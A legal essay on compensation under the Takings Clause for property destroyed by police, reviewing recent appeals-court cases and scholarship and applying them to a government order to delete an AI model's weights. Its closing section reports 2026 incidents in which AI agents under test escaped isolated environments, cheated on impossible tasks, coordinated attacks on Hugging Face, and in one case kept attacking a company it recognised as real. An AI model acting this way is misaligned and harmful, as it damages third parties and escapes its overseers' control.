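When police wreck a house to reach a suspect, the owner has usually done nothing wrong, and nobody thinks the house was a nuisance. Since 2019, five federal appeals courts have still refused to order compensation in such cases, but they disagree about why. Some of their reasons apply only to police work, while others would free a government from paying for almost any damage it does to protect the public.

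### Four owners and what they lost

In June 2015 an armed man suspected of shoplifting ran from the police and barricaded himself in Leo Lech's house in Greenwood Village, Colorado. Officers spent 19 hours trying to get him out with gas, explosives and an armoured vehicle, and damaged the house so badly that it had to be demolished. Lech said replacing it and its contents cost him nearly $400,000, and the city offered him $5,000. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), the Tenth Circuit ruled against him, reasoning that the officers had used the police power rather than eminent domain and that when a state does so, "its actions do not constitute a taking".

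Vicki Baker had retired to Montana and was about to sell her house in McKinney, Texas, when a fugitive named Wesley Little arrived there on 25 July 2020 with a 15-year-old girl he had kidnapped. Little had once worked at the house as a handyman. Baker's daughter recognised the pair from a Facebook post, let them in, then left on the pretext of going to the supermarket and raised the alarm. Little released the girl but told the police he planned to shoot it out with them. They fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the front and garage doors and drove a tank-like vehicle through the fence. By the time they got in, Little had killed himself (Justice Sotomayor, *Baker v. City of McKinney*, 2024).

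The explosions left Baker's dog blind and deaf, and the gas ruined almost everything she had in the house. The city and her insurer both refused to pay. A jury awarded her $59,656.59, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in October 2023.

In June 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, searched Amy Hadley's house for a murder suspect who had never been there. They had traced his Facebook account to her internet address. They watched the house for an evening without seeing him, and got a search warrant the next day after someone used the account again. Only Hadley's 15-year-old son was at home, and he came out when they called. Hadley arrived before the search and told the officers she had no connection with the suspect. They still launched 30 canisters of tear gas, broke windows, punched holes in walls and tore down her security cameras. She slept in her car for days until the fumes cleared. *Reason*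 reported that her insurance covered only part of the loss. Writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Hadley v. City of South Bend*, Judge Kolar (2025) put her claim at $16,000 and rejected it.

Two months after the South Bend raid, an armed man running from US marshals threw Carlos Pena out of his print shop in Los Angeles and barricaded himself inside. After 13 hours, a police SWAT team fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, roof, door and windows. The man had already escaped. Pena put the damage at more than $60,000. The Marshals Service told him to ask the Los Angeles police, and the city did not answer two claims or a lawyer's letter. Pena's original claim had blamed the fugitive for much of the damage, but the Ninth Circuit assumed that the police had caused all of it. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles*, Judge Bennett (2025) still ruled for the city.

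Baker and Pena both accepted that the police had acted properly, and Hadley did not challenge the warrant or how the officers carried it out. Those concessions isolated the question of whether a city must pay for lawful destruction. They also meant that no judge had to decide how much destruction was necessary, which an AI company would certainly dispute.

### Four rival rules

| Rule | Federal appeals courts | When an owner might still win |
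|---|---|---|
| No claim for anything done under the police power | Seventh, Tenth and Third | The government used eminent domain |
| No claim if the destruction was necessary for public safety | Fifth and Ninth | Officials destroyed property without needing to |
| No claim for a lawful search or arrest | Sixth | The search was unlawful or the force unreasonable |
| Ordinary takings rules | Fourth | The government intended or could foresee the damage |

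The Tenth and Third Circuits adopted the broadest rule, but in unpublished decisions, which do not bind later panels of judges. The Sixth Circuit's rule comes from *Slaybaugh v. Rutherford County* (2024), in which police fired about 35 canisters of tear gas into a house owned by a murder suspect's parents to drive him out.

The Fourth Circuit has not decided a case about a police raid, but it said in *Yawn v. Dorchester County* (2021) that using the police power does not exempt a government from the Takings Clause. A South Carolina county had sprayed pesticide from the air to kill mosquitoes that might carry the Zika virus, and killed a couple's bees as well. The beekeepers lost because the county had neither intended nor foreseen the bees' deaths. Baker would have had little trouble meeting that test, because police who fire dozens of gas grenades into a house expect to damage what is in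 it.

In the Seventh Circuit, the officers' mistake made no difference to Hadley's claim. She would at least have had an argument in the Fifth Circuit, which excuses destruction only where it was "objectively necessary" in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Nobody inside her house was dangerous, and the police had taken a day to decide to go in. But a court applying that test could still judge the danger by what the officers reasonably believed.

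### The Seventh Circuit's broad rule

Kolar followed *Johnson v. Manitowoc County* (2011), a case about a landlord whose tenant was a murder suspect. Police with a warrant ripped up carpet, cut pieces out of a couch and jackhammered the garage floor to look for blood. The Seventh Circuit spent most of its opinion on whether the search was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. It then called the landlord's takings claim a "non-starter", because the Takings Clause does not apply when the government damages or keeps property under any power except eminent domain.

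That sentence cannot be right as a general statement, because the landlord in the 1982 cable television case won against a valid police-power regulation, and so did Lucas. Kolar admitted that Hadley had made "some sound observations" about how briefly *Johnson* dealt with the question, and he declined to decide whether *Johnson*'s rule reaches beyond damage from a lawful search warrant. Later that year, though, the same court relied on the police power to uphold Chicago's uncompensated seizure of cars over parking tickets, which involved no search warrant.

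*Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) is the Supreme Court decision that most helps the Seventh Circuit's position. A man had used a car he owned jointly with his wife for sex with a prostitute, and the state confiscated it. His wife, who had done nothing wrong, wanted to be paid for her share. The Court refused because the state had already lawfully acquired the car under a power other than eminent domain. *Bennis* is good authority for confiscating property used in crimes, which governments have done for centuries. It is much weaker authority for refusing to pay for Hadley's bed and clothes, which nobody had used in a crime.

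Kolar pointed out that Hadley could have sued the officers under the Fourth Amendment for an unreasonable search. He conceded she would have had to overcome qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials unless they violated clearly established rights. But Hadley's complaint was that lawful police work had cost her $16,000, and a remedy for unreasonable searches would not help her if the search was reasonable. This leads to the odd result that an owner may collect from a reckless officer but never from a careful one who does the same damage.

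### The Federal Circuit and the expired drugs

A large claim over a federal order against an AI company would go to the Federal Circuit on appeal, and judges disagree about which rule that court follows. Sotomayor grouped it with the Seventh Circuit in 2024. A year later Bennett listed it among the courts that reject a general police-power exception, and both judges had a Federal Circuit decision to cite.

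Bennett cited *Acadia Technology, Inc. v. United States* (2006), in which the government had seized imported computer parts over counterfeit marks and kept them for more than four years. The importers lost, but the judges wrote that it is "insufficient" for a government to invoke its police powers without regard to the public's benefit and the owner's burden.

Sotomayor cited *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008). Federal agents were investigating a pharmacy supplied by AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler. They searched the pharmacy under a valid warrant and seized a large quantity of AmeriSource's drugs as evidence. Nobody accused the wholesaler of a crime. It asked for the drugs back while it could still sell them, but the government kept them until they expired. The Federal Circuit refused compensation because seizing property to enforce the criminal law is an exercise of the police power,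 not a taking for public use.

The judges in *AmeriSource* borrowed a phrase from *Acadia* about the power to "condemn contraband or noxious goods", but the drugs were ordinary medicines, neither contraband nor noxious. They belonged to an innocent company, and the prosecutors wanted them as evidence. That makes *AmeriSource* a harder case for the government than *Acadia*, and the court's answer is not very satisfying, since a prosecutor who needs an office or a photocopier for a trial has to pay for it.

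Still, *AmeriSource* is the law for federal seizures of evidence. If the FBI took an AI company's servers under a warrant and kept them until the models on them were obsolete, the company would probably lose a suit for compensation. Applying the case to an order to delete a model would be a stretch, because deletion preserves no evidence for a trial.

The Federal Circuit cannot have meant that the police power always excuses payment, because it had made the government pay for the Yanceys' quarantined turkeys in 1990. In the bump stock case of 2021, Judge Taranto declined to say how far any such exception goes. The government argued for a broad one in *Bachmann v. United States* (2017), claiming that no valid use of the police power is a taking. The Court of Federal Claims agreed that property damaged in law enforcement is not taken for public use. It reasoned that the owner benefits from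 the enforcement of criminal laws along with everyone else, but the others don't have to pay for the damage.

### The Ninth Circuit looks to the founding

Bennett did not decide whether there is a general police-power exception, the question that divides the other courts. He held only that there is no taking when officers destroy property while acting reasonably "in the necessary defense of public safety".

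He based this mainly on history. Magna Carta forbade the king's officers to take corn without paying. Massachusetts promised in 1641 to pay for cattle and goods it took for public service, and Virginia promised in 1777 to pay for livestock it took for the army. But New York paid only for improved land, and courts in Pennsylvania and South Carolina rejected claims from owners of unimproved land. Bennett concluded from this record that the founding generation had no uniform rule. Neither he nor Pena could find a case from the period in which a government had to pay for property it destroyed out of necessity to protect the public, and he counted this against Pena.

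The silence proves very little, because the federal clause did not yet bind cities and eighteenth-century towns had constables and night watchmen rather than SWAT teams. Judge Michelle Friedland, who agreed with the result in *Pena* but not with Bennett's reasons, also objected that he had made the owner search for precedents when *Lucas* assigns that burden to the government. The decision Bennett cited for giving weight to silence concerned due process.

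Bennett said little about the wording of the clause. He noted in passing that James Madison's first draft protected people from having to "relinquish" property, which suggests that Madison was thinking mostly of direct seizures. But Congress adopted different words for reasons that are unknown.

Bennett's main founding-era precedent was *Sparhawk*, the Philadelphia flour case, which he found "particularly persuasive" because the Supreme Court later cited it in *Caltex*. Friedland replied that the Pennsylvania judges had said the seizure "can, indeed, only be justified" by the state of war. The later Supreme Court cases that Bennett relied on for *Sparhawk*'s principle were all about war too. Bennett answered that the Court in *Caltex* had described the principle in terms of any imminent peril, such as a fire. He is right, and this supports his position better than any of his eighteenth-century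 evidence.

Bennett was less careful with Vattel, the writer on international law whom Justice Field had quoted so selectively in 1887. He acknowledged that Vattel wanted the state to pay for damage done "deliberately and by way of precaution", but not for losses from necessity "and by mere accident". He put Pena's shop in the second group, even though the SWAT team had deliberately fired dozens of canisters through the roof.

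Bennett also had to address courts that had favored compensation for property destroyed to stop fires. Georgia's Supreme Court wrote in 1849 that officials may destroy property to stop a fire, a pestilence or an advancing army, but that the owners are "nevertheless entitled, under the Constitution, to just compensation". A New Jersey court had taken a similar view the year before. Other state courts disagreed, and Bennett found them more persuasive, particularly since *Lucas* had quoted *Bowditch* with approval. That is a fair reading of the precedents, but they fall far short of two centuries of settled law.

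### Friedland's narrower ground

Friedland would have ruled for the city because the police have always had a privilege to enter property and use reasonable force to make an arrest. If that privilege limits every owner's title, Pena never had a right to keep the officers out, so they took nothing from him. The Sixth Circuit had used the same reasoning in *Slaybaugh*.

She found cases going back to 1783, when a Connecticut court held that an officer with a warrant was not liable for breaking down a door to look for a fugitive. The privilege applies only if the search or arrest is lawful and the officers reasonably believe the suspect is there, and they can still be liable for unnecessary harm. In *Cedar Point* the Supreme Court said that lawful searches "cannot be said to take any property right from landowners".

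Her rule is much easier to limit than the alternatives because it depends on a search or an arrest. The government couldn't use it to defend an order to close a laboratory, for example. But a right to break down a door doesn't obviously include a right to destroy a shop's printing equipment. The old cases were also trespass suits against individual officers, so the objection to the fire cases applies to them too.

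Friedland answered the fairness principle in *Armstrong* by writing that the fugitive, not the government, made Pena bear the burden, because the fugitive picked Pena's shop. Although the fugitive deserves the blame, the police fired the tear gas. A government that builds a road through a farm to replace one washed out by a river still pays the farmer.

Bennett rejected Friedland's approach because state law defines property rights, and the California Supreme Court had not taken that approach in a similar case. In *Customer Co. v. City of Sacramento* (1995), the court denied compensation for damage caused by law enforcement without saying that the owner lacked a property right. Friedland thought the California judges had not considered the question.

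### What the Baker dissenters answered

In February 2024 the full Fifth Circuit voted eleven to six against rehearing *Baker v. City of McKinney*, leaving the ruling against Baker in place. Judges Jennifer Elrod and Andrew Oldham wrote a dissent that remains the fullest argument against the necessity rule.

They started with the text. The police destroyed Baker's property for a public purpose, and in *Pumpelly v. Green Bay & Mississippi Canal Co.* (1871) the Supreme Court had said it would be "a very curious and unsatisfactory result" if a government could destroy property completely and owe nothing because it had not kept any of it. In their view, the city should therefore have had to prove an exception. Instead, the three judges who first heard the appeal had required Baker to find an earlier owner who won on similar facts, and had researched the history themselves without hearing from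 either side.

Bennett later discounted *Pumpelly* because, as he correctly noted, it interpreted Wisconsin's constitution. But he relied heavily on *Sparhawk*, which didn't interpret any takings clause.

Elrod and Oldham also thought the common-law privilege would excuse too much. The English judges who stated the fire rule in 1606 were deciding whether the king could dig saltpetre for gunpowder on private land, and they used the rule to explain why he could. *Sparhawk* likewise said that Congress could remove supplies the army needed. Taking supplies for an army without payment is probably the abuse that led to the Takings Clause, so the clause can't have preserved everything the privilege allowed.

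The dissenting judges' last argument was that officials in the fire and war cases had only hastened an inevitable loss, whereas Baker's house would have been in perfect condition if the police had stayed away. The older decisions do not fit this distinction perfectly, but it gives judges a principled way to respect *Caltex* without extending it to every emergency. It is also the part of the dissent that the Supreme Court's justices noticed.

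It would also matter a lot for AI, because a company whose model the government deleted as a precaution would normally still have it if officials had done nothing.

### Ambulances, stray bullets and small budgets

Pena's lawyer had told the court that Pena's rule would require payment even where police damaged property to free hostages or rescue people buried alive. Bennett worried that under that rule governments would also have to pay when an ambulance sideswiped a car or a stray bullet broke a shop window, and that officers making "split-second decisions" would have to keep the cost in mind.

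The Fourth Circuit's bee case covers the ambulance and the bullet, because nobody intends those losses. The officers outside Pena's shop had 13 hours, and it is hard to see the harm in a commander using some of that time to consider whether a cheaper method would work as well. Hesitation could be fatal when there are hostages, which is a real worry, though the officer, like a fire chief, would not personally pay the compensation.

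Hadley sought $16,000, a jury awarded Baker just under $60,000, and Kalamazoo, Michigan, agreed in 2022 to pay $150,000 for a home torn down during a standoff. These sums are large for a household but small for a city. Owners can rarely protect themselves in advance, because standard home insurance excludes damage by the authorities, while a city can budget for such losses or insure against them. The case for making the city pay is therefore strong. The same argument doesn't apply to a leading AI company, whose claim might exceed a city's whole budget and whose investors could bear a loss more easily than Hadley could.

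### Sotomayor and Gorsuch write twice

The Supreme Court refused to hear Baker's case on 25 November 2024. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the Court's refusal did not decide who was right. She pointed out that if McKinney had razed the house to build a park, Baker would "undoubtedly" have been paid. The police had destroyed it for a different public benefit, and Baker was bearing the cost alone.

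She accepted that the Court's precedents suggest a necessity exception, at least where the destruction was inevitable. She read *Bowditch* and *Caltex* as cases of inevitable destruction and said they did not resolve Baker's claim, because the damage to Baker's house was "necessary, but not inevitable". She considered it an open question whether the exception should extend that far, and wanted more appeals courts to consider it.

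Property owners kept losing in court. Hadley's lawyers argued in the *Hadley v. City of South Bend Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the circuits now had a "square, acknowledged split" over the police power. They also asked the Supreme Court to rule on cases in which officers intentionally destroy an innocent person's property. On 19 October 2026, the Court declined without comment to hear the Hadley and Pena cases.

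Sotomayor and Gorsuch wrote instead about the third petition the Court refused that day, from the Chicago drivers. The drivers included O'Donnell, whose car the city sold for scrap, and Michael Goree, who had no tickets himself. The unpaid tickets belonged to a co-signer for his car. By one estimate, tickets brought Chicago $264 million in 2016, about 7% of its operating budget.

Sotomayor went further in 2026 than in 2024, when she had called the question serious, by expressing serious concerns about the answer. An extract in Reason's *Gorsuch and Sotomayor unite in another civil liberties case* (2026) quotes her as writing that when a government keeps property for its own use or to pay off a debt, "the talismanic invocation" of law enforcement authority may not be enough to avoid paying. She asked lower courts to ensure that deference to the police power "does not eclipse constitutional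 rights".

But the criticism now concerns a different kind of case. Chicago kept the cars or the proceeds, whereas South Bend and Los Angeles kept nothing. The 2024 statement's point about inevitability helps an owner whose property the government destroyed more than the 2026 statement does. The article in Reason says Sotomayor strongly implied that the Seventh Circuit's rule was unconstitutional. That seems right for cars sold to raise money, but less clear for a house that police filled with tear gas.

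Two justices are also too few to get a case heard, since the Court takes one only if four of the nine want it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, counted nine joint statements of this kind by Sotomayor and Gorsuch, only one of which a third justice joined (*The Occasional Left-Right Sotomayor-Gorsuch Alliance on Liberty-Related Cert. Opinions*, Reason, 2026). Nobody outside the Court knows how the other seven would vote on the merits.

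### Texas and Georgia

State courts can read their own constitutions more generously, and a few have. In *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court let owners sue after police allegedly set fire to a house to drive out escaped prisoners, though it left the city free to plead great public necessity. Minnesota's Supreme Court went further in 1991 and made Minneapolis pay for a house that police had damaged with tear gas and stun grenades. Both constitutions cover property that the government damages or destroys as well as property it takes. The wording helps, but it doesn't decide the matter, because California's constitution also covers damage and its court refused to pay in *Customer Co.*

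Texas extended the principle to regulation in *The Commons of Lake Houston, Ltd. v. City of Houston* (2025). After Hurricane Harvey, Houston required new houses in flood-prone areas to be built higher off the ground, and a developer said the rule had ruined its plans for land beside the lake. A lower court dismissed the claim because the ordinance was a valid use of the police power. The Texas Supreme Court reversed, holding that a valid regulation can still be a taking, and sent the case back for a court to decide whether this one was. The US Supreme Court (2025) declined to hear Houston's appeal that October.

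In September 2026 Georgia also rejected a general police-power exemption, in *Blue 42 Organics*, but kept exceptions for abating a nuisance and for urgent necessity. Georgia's rule is more defensible than the Seventh Circuit's. A government can still act against dangerous property without paying, but instead of just invoking the police power, it has to prove that the property was unlawfully harmful or that the danger was urgent.

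## What decides whether the owner is paid

Outside Georgia, owners have lost even though the government proved neither a nuisance nor an urgent necessity. The table compares the main cases. "Restricted" means the owner kept the property but could not freely use or sell it, and "unpaid" means the owner got nothing for the property's value.

| Case | Source of the danger | How imminent | What the government did | Lost anyway? | Already unlawful? | Owner at fault? | Result |
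|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Surocco* (1853) | Outsider: fire | Immediate | Destroyed | House yes, some goods no | No | No | Unpaid |
| *Russell* (1871) | Outsider: war | Urgent, the army said | Used | No | No | No | Paid |
| *Bowditch* (1880) | Outsider: fire | Immediate | Destroyed | Unclear | No | No | Unpaid |
| *Mugler* (1887) | Use: brewing | Gradual | Restricted | No | Not before the ban | After the ban | Unpaid |
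| *Miller* (1928) | Property: cedars with rust | Gradual | Destroyed | No | No | No | Unpaid |
| *Pewee Coal* (1951) | Outsider: threatened strike | Immediate | Used | No | No | Not at issue | Paid |
| *Caltex* (1952) | Outsider: invading army | Immediate | Destroyed | Probably | No | No | Unpaid |
| *Central Eureka* (1958) | Outsider: wartime shortages | Over months | Restricted | No | No | No | Unpaid |
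| *Yancey* (1990) | Outsider: disease on other farms | Feared | Restricted | No | No | No | Paid |
| *Lucas* (1992) | Use: planned houses | Gradual | Restricted | No | No | No | Owner won |
| *Rith Energy* (1999) | Use: planned mine | Future | Restricted | No | Yes | No | Unpaid |
| *El-Shifa* (2004) | Use: alleged weapons work | Imminent, the President said | Destroyed | No | Never tested | Never tested | Unpaid |
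| *Rose Acre* (2009) | Property: suspect eggs | People already ill | Restricted | No | Not decided | Not shown | Unpaid |
| *Bogorff* (2010) | Outsider: disease in nearby trees | Not proven | Destroyed | Not proven | No | No | Paid |
| *TrinCo* (2013) | Outsider: wildfire | Disputed | Destroyed | Owners said no | No | No | Ended by agreement |
| *McCutchen* (2021) | Use: rapid fire | Not immediate | Ordered destruction | No | Yes, the court assumed | No | Unpaid; similar claims since revived |
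| *Baker* (2023) | Outsider: armed fugitive | Immediate | Destroyed | No | No | No | Unpaid |
| *Hadley* (2025) | Outsider: suspect who was never there | No danger in fact | Destroyed | No | No | No | Unpaid |

### Which facts predict the result

An owner is most likely to be paid if the government used the property. The owners of the steamboats and the coal mine won, even though the government had urgent wartime reasons for taking them. The raisin growers in *Horne* also won after the government demanded part of their crop.

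An owner's claim for payment is weakest when the law already prohibited the use, as it did in *Rith Energy* and as the court assumed it did in *McCutchen*. The *Harvard Law Review* note *"Background Principles" and the General Law of Property* explains that the owner loses nothing in such a case because he never had a right to that use.

Most disputes involve lawful property that the government destroyed or restricted but did not want for itself. In these cases, it matters a great deal how close the danger was. Owners lost when a fire, an army or a gunman was close, and usually did better when officials acted against a danger that might arise later. Owners also tend to lose if their property would have been destroyed anyway. But an owner whose property would have survived isn't guaranteed payment, as Baker's case shows.

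Innocence does little to help an owner get paid. Mugler is the only owner in the table with a conviction, and most of the others who lost had done nothing wrong. It also doesn't help much if somebody else caused the danger. The oil companies in Manila lost even though that was true of them.

The table leaves out the size of the loss, which courts weigh when they judge a regulation under *Penn Central*. But the size of the loss does not reliably separate the owners who were paid from those who were not. Mugler's brewery lost at least 75% of its value and he got nothing, while the Yanceys lost 77% and won. The law had changed in the century between the two cases, and Kansas objected to what Mugler himself was doing, whereas the Yanceys' turkeys were healthy.

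*Miller* is hard to reconcile with the later tree and poultry cases, because the cedars were lawful and didn't have to be felled immediately. A court today might well award the Millers compensation if it considered who should pay separately from whether the trees could be destroyed, but the Supreme Court has never overruled the case.

*Central Eureka* also doesn't fit the pattern, since the mines threatened nobody and the shortages built up over months. But the government never took over the mines, so the Court could treat their closure as ordinary wartime regulation.

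Hadley lost because the police were carrying out a search warrant, which mattered more to the Seventh Circuit than any of the facts in the table. If those facts decided these cases, she would have had a strong claim.

### Paying only for what the government uses

Merrill (2025), in *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"*, criticises the Supreme Court for presuming that every appropriation is a taking and then adding to a list of exceptions. He thinks the words "taken for public use" in the Takings Clause already contain the rule for when the government has to pay. On his reading, it owes compensation when it forces the transfer of a particular asset to serve as a "building block" in a publicly authorised project.

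This would explain why the Union army had to pay for steamboats but the government did not have to pay for the terminals in Manila. It also explains why taxes are not takings, since the government spends tax money rather than using it directly, as it would use land for a road. Merrill notes that in practice governments mostly pay for land they need for things like roads, pipelines and airports. His reason for treating use differently is that a government normally has to buy what it wants to use, and people would have little reason to trade with it if it could seize the same things for nothing.

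Merrill's theory is hard to apply to projects that require an empty space. He accepts that a government must pay for buildings it demolishes to give aircraft a clear path to a runway. But the government has no use for those buildings and only wants them gone, just as Boston's fire engineers wanted buildings gone in 1872 to create a firebreak. Merrill can distinguish the cases only by saying that an airport provides a benefit while a firebreak prevents a harm. Justice Scalia attacked that distinction in *Lucas*, though Merrill thinks Scalia exaggerated the difficulty.

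In borderline cases, Merrill would have courts apply two tests from disputes over building permits: whether the burden on the owner has an essential connection to the harm, and whether it is roughly proportionate to that harm. The tests make sense for a developer whose own project causes the harm, but they are less helpful to someone like Baker, because a court could find almost any loss proportionate compared with the danger from an armed kidnapper.

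Merrill's rule would also make *Yancey* hard to defend, because the government had no use for the turkeys. Under the rule, the government could delete an AI company's model without paying, but would have to pay if it kept the model for its own use.

*Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that no single justification covers all the situations in which courts categorically refuse payment. It divides them into two groups. In the first, the law limits what the owner had from the start, as with nuisances and public rights over navigable water. This group also includes the abolition of slavery, which ended legal ownership of human beings without compensating the enslavers. In the second, the owner clearly had a property right, but courts deny payment for policy reasons, as in emergencies, police investigations and taxation.

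The article collects many fixed rules against owners, which undermines the assumption lawyers often make that fixed rules favour owners and balancing tests favour the government. The Yanceys, for example, won under the *Penn Central* balancing test, while Hadley lost under a fixed rule. The article also shows that exclusions that seem firm have conditions and exceptions, so judges still have to weigh the public interest.

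This describes the law more accurately than Merrill's single principle, but it gives a judge less help with a new kind of case. Merrill's complaint about the Supreme Court's list also applies here. If courts can keep adding exceptions for different reasons, the duty to pay begins to look like another custom they might abandon.

### Paying for what the government destroys

Other scholars think the courts have been wrong to excuse the government from paying for emergency destruction. Muller (2006), in *As Much upon Tradition as upon Principle*, a title taken from Justice Holmes's doubts about the fire cases, disputes, among other things, the story that the Lord Mayor let London burn because he feared a lawsuit. According to Lee (2015), in *Emergency Takings*, Muller uses Samuel Pepys's diary to argue that the mayor was eagerly pulling houses down, and that starting earlier would not have saved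 the city. If Muller is right, defenders of the doctrine can no longer use their favourite example of an official who hesitated.

Muller also rejects the comparison between a house in a fire's path and a nuisance. If standing in the way of public safety made a building a nuisance, the government could take land for a prison or an airport without paying. He adds that a house that has not caught fire is at most a potential nuisance, and that the state can act only against an actual one. Lee doubts this last point because courts can stop a threatened nuisance before it does harm, if the evidence is strong enough. Lee's objection is good, and it matters for dangerous technology that has not yet hurt anyone. But the comparison still fails because the owner of an ordinary house has done nothing to create the threat.

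Tony Smith, a law student, is more sympathetic to the doctrine in *Take in Case of Emergency* (2025) and tries to ground it in the clause's text and history. He still complains that courts and academics have stretched it, in some cases to climate policy and access to public toilets.

Lee mainly argues that courts confuse the need to destroy property with a need not to pay for it. A firebreak works whether or not anyone compensates the owner. He compares compensation to paying for bread in a shop. The customer does not wrong the shopkeeper by taking the loaf, but paying is part of what makes taking it legitimate. So, on Lee's view, the government can't avoid paying just by showing that it acted properly.

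Lee also points out that lawyers make opposite claims about incentives. They usually say that having to pay stops governments from taking too much property, but in emergencies they say it would make officials destroy too little. Lee knows of no evidence that officials are naturally more reluctant to destroy property in emergencies. They may even have private reasons to do it. During the New York fire of 1835, the mayor who ordered several warehouses demolished held substantial shares in fire insurance companies.

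Some defenders of not paying reply that owners have already received something in return, because firebreaks limit fire damage and so lower insurance premiums. Lee answers that everyone gets the lower premiums, while one owner loses the building. Premiums fall because the city can create firebreaks, and refusing to pay the owner doesn't make a firebreak more effective.

Lee accepts two reasons for paying less than the full amount. Records may be lost, leaving no proof of who owned what, or a disaster may leave the government unable to afford every claim. Where money is the problem, he proposes partial compensation. He thinks strained public finances explain some of the old decisions, because judges who believed they had to award either full compensation or nothing awarded nothing. The evidence for this is good for the Civil War, since President Grant openly worried about the cost when he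 vetoed payments. It is weaker for *Caltex*, where Lee relies mostly on the Korean War and the start of the Cold War as background.

The biggest legal obstacle to partial payment is the Supreme Court's call for "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken" in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), which Lee quotes. Lee points out that market value already leaves many owners worse off, because it ignores what a home is worth to the person living there. But market value doesn't depend on who pays it, whereas under his proposal an owner would receive less for the same house if a poor town destroyed it than if a rich one did.

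Lee has the better argument about fairness, but Merrill comes closer to predicting what courts will do. Merrill's approach is also much easier for a lower court bound by *Caltex* to follow.

### Who has to prove the emergency

If an emergency excuses payment, the government should have to prove there was one. In *Mitchell*, the U.S. Supreme Court required the officer to prove "the nature and character of the emergency" to a jury. In *Russell*, a claim against the government itself, the Court repeated that "the emergency must be shown to exist". The Federal Circuit put the same burden on the government in *TrinCo*. Lee also cites a 1992 New York decision that required anyone relying on public necessity to show that, before destroying the property, they had tried reasonable ways to eliminate the threat and failed.

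Other courts have required much less of the government. In *El-Shifa* it did not have to prove anything about the factory, and in *Hadley* it did not need an emergency. The Montana ranchers had to prove that firefighting had left them worse off before the court would consider necessity. Under *Penn Central*, the owner also has to persuade the court that a regulation goes too far. The government may therefore avoid having to prove an emergency by calling its action a regulation.

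The *TrinCo* approach is the most sensible because officials know what they saw, what advice they received and which alternatives they considered. The owner may have been miles away and may never see the intelligence or scientific reports behind the decision.

### Whether later evidence counts

Judges usually assess an emergency as it reasonably appeared at the time. Chief Justice Taney took that view in *Mitchell*, and Alaska's Supreme Court did the same in 2014. *TrinCo* requires an "actual emergency", but the Federal Circuit did not have to decide what happens if officials reasonably but mistakenly believe there is one.

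Taney was stricter about accusations against the owner. Colonel Doniphan had heard rumours that Harmony planned to leave the army and trade illegally with the enemy. Taney wrote that "mere suspicions of an illegal intention" did not justify seizing an American's goods, and that the officers had to show the intention existed. Similarly, in Holmes's 1891 decision about the healthy horse, the officials' belief that it had glanders did not defeat the owner's claim.

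A necessity defense can allow for a reasonable mistake because a commander cannot wait to learn whether an army is really coming. But if the government says it owes nothing because the property was unlawful or diseased, that has to be true. If the government ordered action against an AI model because it reasonably but wrongly believed an attack was imminent, it might therefore succeed on necessity. It might still fail on nuisance if the model turned out to be harmless.

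Lee separates the question of whether the government may destroy property from the question of whether it must pay for it. A court using that distinction could excuse a reasonable mistake about an emergency and still order compensation for the owner, as Taney wanted, but *Caltex* is an obstacle to that approach.

Later evidence can help an owner, but if officials delete the only copies of a model, nobody can test whether it was dangerous. The case may then depend on whether the government has to prove the danger or the owner has to disprove it.

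## Deleting a dangerous model's weights: five worked scenarios

Unlike Charles Hall with his Boston premises, an AI company can keep exact copies of its model's weights in another city, and every copy works as well as the original.

Unlike a thief who takes barrels of flour, a thief who copies weights leaves the company's own copy intact, so the company can still sell access to the model. It loses some of its advantage over rivals, and it could lose trade secret protection altogether if the thief publishes the weights.

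To remove a danger by deleting weights, officials have to find every copy. A company may keep copies in each data centre that serves its customers, and it also saves versions called checkpoints during training. Outsiders can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers to imitate it, which Musser notes costs far less than training the original. If a thief already has a copy, deleting the company's copies destroys its property without removing the danger.

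Officials may also have an alternative to destruction that fire engineers did not. Weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto computers and runs them, so officials could encrypt a copy and lock it away at almost no cost. That might end the danger while preserving much of the model's value, and a court could later have experts test the sealed copy. Since reasonable alternatives count against a necessity defence under *TrinCo*, a government that deletes the last copy should expect to explain why it didn't seal that copy instead.

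### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and confined the agents to isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI, the agents got onto the internet on 8 July through flaws in a shared software service. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

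OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, estimated that about 1,200 agents were on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If the government had ordered OpenAI to delete both, a court deciding compensation would have struggled to put a price on the research model, which had no customers and which OpenAI never planned to release. The claim for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been very different, because deleting it would have destroyed a product that OpenAI sells.

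OpenAI stopped the research model without deleting it. The company shut down everything running the model, moved the checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Staff reported the weights locked down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. If OpenAI could overlook a checkpoint on its own computers, outside officials could easily do the same. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and said the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

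The disclosure prompted the rival developer Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, while an internal research model stopped when it realised the same thing. None of the models copied itself out of the test.

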